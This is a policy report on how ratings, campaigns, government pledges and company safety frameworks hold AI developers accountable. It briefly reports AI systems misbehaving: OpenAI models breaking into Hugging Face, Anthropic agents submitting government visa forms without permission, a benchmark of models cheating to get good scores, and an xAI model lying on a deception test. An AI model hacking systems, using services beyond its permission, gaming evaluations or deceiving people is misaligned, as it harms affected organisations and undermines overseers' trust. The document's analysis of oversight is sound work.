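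One change does come directly from the Index. In December 2025, five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). But answering counts towards a company's grade, and it takes much less work than changing how the company tests its models.

Whistleblowing policies are a more promising case. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized companies for not publishing theirs, and *Call on AI companies* cited this criticism in a campaign to get them published. At that point only OpenAI had published its policy, under public pressure. Anthropic had also published one by the summer of 2026.

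New laws and rules may also explain why Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives publishing such a policy as an example of a healthy risk culture, and California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Anthropic may have been responding to the grade, the campaign, the new rules or its own staff. The cause is also unclear for the safety frameworks, which five companies published or updated as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Meta's rise also followed a change of leadership.

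Companies have retreated from some of their most demanding promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The best grade in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index was Anthropic's C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Three editions later, the best grade is a C+. Judging by this record, the Index has mostly described what companies were already doing, though it may have sped up some easy disclosures.

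The institute does not expect grades to be enough. Its president, Max Tegmark, blamed the poor December 2025 results on a lack of regulation (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*).

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have better evidence on ratings in industries with hundreds or thousands of firms. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied what happened when an agency that rated companies for investors expanded its coverage and gave some companies their first environmental ratings. Companies with poor ratings went on to improve their environmental performance more than others did. The improvement came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those that had cheap ways to improve.

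Higher safety grades do not always mean less harm. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) found no sound evidence that grading caused the fall in illness. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

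Naming individual offenders can also influence other firms. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began to issue press releases about sites where it had imposed large fines. Matthew Johnson, in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), compared cases just above and just below the fine that triggered a press release. Nearby workplaces broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries after a release. He estimated that the agency would have needed 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

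This is strong evidence that shaming can work, but the agency's inspectors could also enter a workplace, establish that its owner had broken the law and fine other owners who did the same. The institute has none of these powers over AI companies. The environmental study also suggests that AI companies will respond to poor grades mainly where improvement costs little or regulators are already watching.

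### Objections to the ratings

Critics can argue that ratings reward paperwork. A company with a long safety framework may earn a better grade than one with careful engineers and few publications, and the institute admits that it may undervalue safety culture. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), from the business technology site eWeek, notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) points out that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, was also facing questions about whether the American military had used the company's technology in an attack on an Iranian girls' school.

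The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial test of the Index. OpenAI led on risk assessment, though its grade was only a C+, and within weeks of the evidence deadline its models attacked Hugging Face. The grade gave little warning of the attack, but the experts had identified a real gap in OpenAI's testing in their written comments, noting that outsiders finished testing its models only after the company had used them widely inside.

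Raters can partly avoid the paperwork problem by testing the models themselves. The AI security company Gray Swan launched a tracker in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often a model cheats to get a good score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Such tests don't show whether a model's developer protects whistleblowers or would delay a release.

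Another complaint is that raters have agendas. The Future of Life Institute organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit developing superintelligence, and its Index counts whether companies endorsed it. But this is only one of 37 indicators, the outside experts set the grades, and the institute publishes the evidence so that others can set their own grades. Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), yet his company xAI received an F. Still, several of the experts are campaigners, and a panel with other views might have put less weight on existential risk. Gray Swan also has potential conflicts of interest. OpenAI's model cheated least, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

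The most serious objection is that companies choose what raters can see. The Index partly counters this by giving low grades to companies that disclose little, so companies with decent practices benefit from describing them. But candour can draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and the experts then criticised the delay its answer revealed. A company with a similar delay and a less informative answer avoided that criticism. Raters could reduce this problem by treating a refusal to answer as harshly as the worst plausible answer.

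### Campaign groups

Someone still has to act on safety ratings. *Corporate campaigns work* argues that AI safety lacks organisations whose permanent staff keep pressing particular companies to meet specific demands. The Midas Project tried this with Cognition, which makes an AI programmer. The group could find no published safety policy from Cognition and got no reply to its emails, so it asked the public to sign a petition and to ask the company directly about its policy.

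Animal welfare groups have used sustained campaigns of this kind to persuade hundreds of food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Many American farms have since moved hens out of cages, though partly because of laws in California and other states. The demand was also simple, and campaigners can check whether a supermarket still sells eggs from caged hens. It is harder to campaign for longer testing of AI models, because campaigners can't check whether a developer has tested a model for long enough.

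It can be just as hard to tell whether a campaign on AI has succeeded. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026, the campaign website OpenAI Report Card said the appointment looked like a public relations move after the uproar over Hugging Face. But an agreement with California's attorney general already required the foundation to add a director by late October. Publicity may still have influenced whom it chose.

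A lack of money also limits these groups. The Midas Project says that some philanthropic institutions find campaigns against AI companies too controversial and risky to fund, so it relies on individual donors.

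## Promises made to governments, and whether they were kept

Governments can usually get a meeting with a chief executive more easily than campaign groups can. In 2023, 2024 and 2026, they used that advantage to obtain safety promises from leading AI companies without passing a law.

A company's promise to a government is public, so breaking it looks worse than skipping a precaution the company never mentioned. Journalists and researchers can also compare the company's conduct with what it promised. Such promises usually come with a threat, seldom stated, that the government will legislate if companies do not keep them. But a promise does little to help outsiders notice a breach unless the company also promises to disclose what it does.

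*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how voluntary commitments can fail: a company can decline to join, join and do nothing, carry out only part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check. A pledge can also make the public believe a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. That belief could weaken demand for a law, as voluntary environmental programmes did in the experiments on pre-emption.

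### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI never did.

The White House barely hid the threat of regulation in its September announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. It said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" while working with companies on steps they could take immediately. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded the executive order on AI that President Biden issued that October, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

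The commitments signed in July covered very few models, because they applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 or any other model already released. A company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having promised to test it. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so that the commitments would also apply to new models from companies behind the leaders.

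### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

The White House did not define what would count as keeping the commitments, so Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 passages from the text into a yes-or-no question. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, with some help from an AI search tool, and awarded a point where they found enough evidence. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

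Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would agree about half the time, so the wording of the commitments left much open to interpretation.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst, with 4 (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The table shows the average and the scores of the four frontier developers among the 16. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

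| Commitment | Questions | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, with inside and outside testers | 3 | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
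| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Report capabilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| All | 30 | 53% | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% |

On some questions, all or nearly all the companies scored the same. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also how they advertise them. All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing good practice, a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

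The commitment to protect model weights shows how the scoring worked. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so the companies promised to guard them. Wang and colleagues asked three questions:

1. Does the company store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment?
2. Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders, such as an employee who might steal the weights?
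3. Does it limit access to the people whose jobs require it?

Anthropic earned the first two points because it had described measures such as controls that need two people's approval, and its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because it had described tools for managing access but had not specifically stated that it restricted access to the weights. OpenAI and Microsoft earned the first and third points, Google only the third, Amazon only the first, and Meta none.

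The paper gives two averages for this commitment. The headline average is 17%, with 11 companies at zero. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks instead of zero, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. Palantir may have received the points by default because it mostly uses other companies' models. On either count, most of the companies had published nothing to show they were keeping one of their most important promises.

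### Reading the scores

A zero may mean a company kept quiet about something it did. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to tell thieves about its defences. Adobe said it had red-teamed its image generator, but it received a zero for internal red-teaming because it had not made clear which risks it tested for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that at least one company met each of the three security questions. The others could probably have disclosed as much without helping an attacker.

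A company may have earned a point for something it would have done anyway. Companies scored highest on average for marking AI-generated sound and images. Those that made no such material received the points automatically, but the eight that did make it still averaged 84%. Six of those eight help run a coalition that sets a standard for recording where an image came from. It grew out of an initiative that Adobe, Microsoft, Twitter and the New York Times led in 2020, three years before the commitments. OpenAI had likewise described outside red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed.

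A point is also a weak measure of how well a company did something. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave such points for what they considered the minimum required for public accountability, and a stricter standard would have lowered many scores.

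The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Time under the pledge seems unlikely to explain the gap, because the two groups signed only two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the search ended. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. This is largely the same result as before, because all six forum members were among the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than most of the later signatories, though its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024. The six members are also among the richest companies on the list, with staff to write the documents that earned points. Mostly the same companies signed early,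 joined the forum, had money and were already interested in safety, so 16 scores are too few to separate the effects of these factors.

The study therefore measures how much public evidence of compliance the companies had provided. Estimating what the commitments changed would require scoring the same companies on their conduct before July 2023, and ideally scoring some that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original companies what had changed, for MIT Technology Review, and all but Inflection replied. She found some progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research but less on sharing information and reporting, according to Wang and colleagues. Her evidence came largely from the companies' own accounts, so it does not establish what they would have done without a pledge.

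Even keeping a promise may not solve the problem behind it. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 23 people about synthetic media, meaning realistic images, video and audio that AI has made or significantly altered. Thirteen came from companies, news organisations and civil society groups that had taken part in two Partnership on AI projects, a contest for software that detects fakes and a voluntary framework for people who make and distribute synthetic media. The other ten were policymakers, whom she included partly because they might be more critical of voluntary efforts.

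From these interviews, Leibowicz concluded that AI labels and similar technical measures have limits as a way to govern synthetic media. She found that trust was critical, both among the organisations working on the problem and from audiences towards the measures meant to help them. One policymaker called synthetic media "tricky because the policy question is multiple questions". A company can mark every image it generates, earn full points, and still leave viewers unsure what to believe. Leibowicz had worked on both projects herself, which gave her unusual access but also a stake in them. The importance of trust among the organisations also suggests a weakness of pledges in general, since a company has less reason to keep its promises if it doubts that its rivals will keep theirs.

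### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

Wang and colleagues group the eight Seoul commitments under three aims, namely better risk management, clearer accountability and enough openness towards outsiders. The companies promised to assess the severe risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no precaution could keep its risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these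 points before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Google DeepMind had published one days before it. Naver published its own later in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 followed in February 2025, the month of the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and finished in August. Mistral and Zhipu.ai had no framework by the deadline, and Mistral still had none in mid-2026.

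The rush in February is better evidence than any of the White House scores that a pledge can change conduct. Five companies with very different businesses are unlikely to have finished similar documents in the same month by chance. But a company can write such a document without delaying or redesigning a model. The promise that could burden companies most was not to develop a model whose risks no precaution could make tolerable, and it has fared worse. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all Seoul signatories, had weakened or dropped their own earlier commitments to pause.

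The summit's hosts could do little about late or missing frameworks. The commitments carried no penalty, and the signatories answered to many governments. A French company that missed the deadline had no reason to fear a South Korean law unless it did a lot of business there.

### The White House accord of 2026

The third pledge followed a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The signatories included all five American frontier developers, among them xAI, which had stayed out in 2023. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, executives from Palantir, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple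 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord fits on one page. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
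2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can choose its own auditor and, for now, its own tests.

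Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He has also ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. That removes much of the threat of regulation behind the 2023 commitments. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

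The companies still face some threat of government action. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The White House also has other ways to pressure them. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. One of its members chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which could conceivably treat a broken promise as deception. However, the White House has not given the task force a formal role in enforcing the accord.

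The task force had to deal with an incident within days. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this incident prompted the task force's first "action", and by mid-October the task force was telling AI developers to report such incidents. Clayton said that companies are responsible if their products hack websites, and that his officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

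The applications came before the accord, so Anthropic did not break it. But they show why the first layer matters, since a model that fills in government forms without permission is using a system in a way nobody intended. Clayton said that the government must now turn the companies' commitments into action, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. The task force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it was starting work in mid-October, so the recommendations should be ready by about February 2027.

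The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force's leaders and the companies met and agreed on some. By 31 December, according to CNA, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. None of these deadlines had arrived in early December, so it was too early to judge whether the companies would meet them.

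Anthropic and OpenAI had already given outside evaluators access, and either company could plausibly name one of them under the third layer. If it did, the accord would change little about its practices, as with many of the points in the 2023 scores. The December deadline will be a better test of the accord for Google, Meta and xAI.

### Writing a pledge that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues draw three lessons for future pledges. A pledge should state precisely what its goal is and what evidence would show that a company had reached it. Its promises should suit each company's business. And the public should be able to check whether the company kept its promises, for example through a report six months later on what it did about each one.

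The Seoul deadline was precise enough for anyone to see that Mistral missed it. Compliance with the thresholds was harder to judge because each company could decide for itself which risks were intolerable. The accord now has dates too, but its standards remain loose. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, let it examine one model for a week, and reasonably claim to have kept its promise. A more precise promise would state which models the auditor must assess, what it may inspect and how long before release it must start.

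Some promises did not suit the companies that made them. Everyone who signed the 2023 commitments promised to protect model weights, including companies that mostly did not develop models. Meta's score of zero raises a similar difficulty, since it had released the weights of its main Llama models for anyone to download. The Seoul commitments also applied the same terms to a phone maker and to OpenAI. Wang and colleagues prefer the approach of a 2024 White House pledge against sexual abuse images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to the platforms they ran.

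The accord does better in one respect, because five of its six signatories are frontier developers. But Nvidia's greatest influence on AI safety comes from selling chips, and the accord contains no promise about who can buy those chips or on what terms. Microsoft and Amazon supply much of the computing that frontier developers use, and neither signed. A pledge that covered the whole supply chain would need separate promises for chipmakers and cloud companies.

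**Verification.** The Seoul signatories had to publish their frameworks, so outsiders could read and compare them, but it was much harder to see whether a company followed its framework. The accord is even weaker on this point, because auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and no company has to publish the auditors' findings. The signatories write that the four layers will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the public may learn little more than that a company has an auditor.

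A separate White House scheme for voluntary reviews of new models has the same weakness. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the scheme's framework by 1 August but would not comment on whether they planned to publish it. If the framework stays unpublished, companies that the White House has not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing its terms.

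Verification need not take a company much effort. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same. Such a page is still the company's own account, and Wang and colleagues found overstated claims in similar statements by other companies. Meta, for example, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with other companies. Salesforce counted towards its commitments a program that rewards people for reporting flaws, without stating that the program covered its AI systems.

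## Companies' own safety frameworks, and how they change

A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The developer can revise the policy and usually judges for itself whether it has complied. Even so, these frameworks contain the most detailed safety promises AI companies have made, and rules in California and the European Union now build on them.

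### How a framework works

Most frameworks follow a similar sequence. Anthropic's rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as they stood in 2025, are a typical example:

1. The company sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger protection. One of Anthropic's, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), was the ability to give significant help with making and using such weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as a science degree.
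2. It tests its models for that ability, usually before release and at set intervals. The testers try to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak test could make a dangerous model look harmless.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Some protect the model's weights from theft. Others stop users from getting dangerous help, such as classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
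4. Senior managers decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after receiving reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the model until they are.

The people who apply a company's safety framework can often relax it too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that executives typically have final authority. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives a regulator a veto. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it and accept whatever risk remains. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic can change its policy if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer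 propose the change and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The sequence also assumes that a test gives a clear answer. Anthropic (2026) admitted when it announced version 3.0 of its policy that the answer was often unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biology, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The company introduced the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases, but it had little evidence to persuade rivals and governments to do the same.

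### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. By December 2025 METR counted twelve. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of oversight, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing.

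Imitation probably explains some of the earliest frameworks. Anthropic claims that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones "within a few months", although Google DeepMind's came eight months later, just before the Seoul summit. OpenAI published its framework in 2023, before the Seoul pledge, and may have copied Anthropic or taken the idea directly from METR.

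The Seoul pledge is a better explanation for most of the others, given the rush to publish frameworks in February 2025. All twelve companies in METR's count had signed it, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published anything. However, of the twenty companies that had joined the pledge by the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had still published no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

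No law required the first versions of these frameworks. Most of the twelve were already public when California passed SB 53 in 2025. But companies could see legislation coming well before then, so expected law could still have been a motive. Law is more likely to have influenced later revisions, which companies wrote knowing the Californian and European requirements.

### What the frameworks promise

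Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted areas. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

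The last column of the table takes the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion and combines them.

| Area | Best company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
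| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

OpenAI came second with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%.

A company could therefore score three times the median by copying what its peers had already promised. The gap is widest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, but G42 was the only AI company with a full risk committee of managers, and seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have not adopted governance practices that already exist elsewhere, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

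Some promises were weak or missing in every company's framework. Every company scored below 25% on stating, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The benchmark is demanding because aviation and nuclear power had decades of accidents to learn from, so a low score was to be expected. As with the AI Safety Index, companies can also gain points for paperwork, because the scores measure a framework's wording and not the company's conduct. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

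### How the wording loosened

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both revisions lowered some scores. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, that August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds, including those for cyberattacks, which Grok 4, released in July, exceeded.

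One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework compared the pace with "historical rates" and gave no figure. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The revision was not weaker in every respect, since it covered more kinds of risk than any other company's framework. But neither company explained the looser wording, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

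Anthropic has been more open about its changes. It had issued nine versions of its policy by late 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and it keeps a public log of the differences between them. The most important change came in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to comply with its own safety procedures, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recounts. This requirement applied regardless of what rivals did, but version 3.0 of the policy removed it.

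Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly argues from a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

In its announcement, Anthropic added that test results were too ambiguous to make a strong public case, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company could not meet the hardest requirements alone. A RAND report had called security that could stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the highest safety levels in a way that was easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

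Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public.

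Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the situation Anthropic considered likely. In Granovetter's terms, the company's threshold used to be 0, and now a single holdout can keep it from being met.

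*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change published on the day the new policy was released, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers disputed this, and one exchange under the post concerned an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delay "if needed" and mentioned no exception for rivals that kept going. The defence is right about the escape clause, so the rewrite weakened the policy less than the headlines suggested. But that also means Anthropic got credit for more than two years for a firmer promise than it had made.

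In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher replies for the Midas Project that the outcome was predictable. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had argued that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not accept promises that cut their returns. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that one company cannot carry the burden alone, but concludes that the rules should bind everyone.

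Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous capability could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. His account is a serious argument against strict rules when a company runs its own tests, but a weaker one for dropping the slowdown requirement, since the company could have let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

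Later versions partly answered the critics. Anthropic (2026) explains in its revision log that version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training that summer and later delayed its next model, so it did not need a pledge to stop. But without one, outsiders lost a way to predict when it would stop and grounds for complaint if it did not.

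### Clauses about rivals

Other frameworks also let a developer relax its standards when a competitor is less careful. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allows it to consider how much a release would add to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's highest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a Meta model could fall below it if another company had a similar one. Even before the rewrite, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, since its contribution to the risk would then be small.

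This reasoning makes some sense for misuse, since criminals can turn to whichever model has the weakest safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. But the reasoning does not apply to accidents, because a rival's careless training does nothing to reduce the chance that a developer's own model will break out of a test.

Such clauses can also lower standards step by step without any company breaking its framework. Suppose each framework lets a company accept up to 10% more risk than its riskiest competitor. After ten releases, each at the limit, the industry would be accepting about 2.6 times as much risk as at the start.

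### Alleged breaches

The Midas Project tracks changes to company policies and possible violations of them. The table gives three cases that Gallagher describes.

| Company | Its own rule | What it did | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model rated "High" for cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developer did not intend | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first such model, in February 2026, while acknowledging that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
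| Google | New evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance | Released an update of its Deep Think mode in February 2026 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and relied on the older model's published evaluations | Deep Think ran on the older model; Google later said it had also done further safety tests |
| xAI | No release of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, a week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |

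The case against xAI is the strongest, because its rule set a numerical limit and the model missed it by a wide margin. xAI's reply is also weak, since a coding model that takes actions on a computer may do more harm by deceiving people than a chatbot would. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

The other two are harder to judge. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought OpenAI's rule was unambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure how long a model can work alone, which would make the rule hard to apply even as OpenAI interprets it. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after Deep Think, and the Midas Project inferred, plausibly but without proof, that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced new model.

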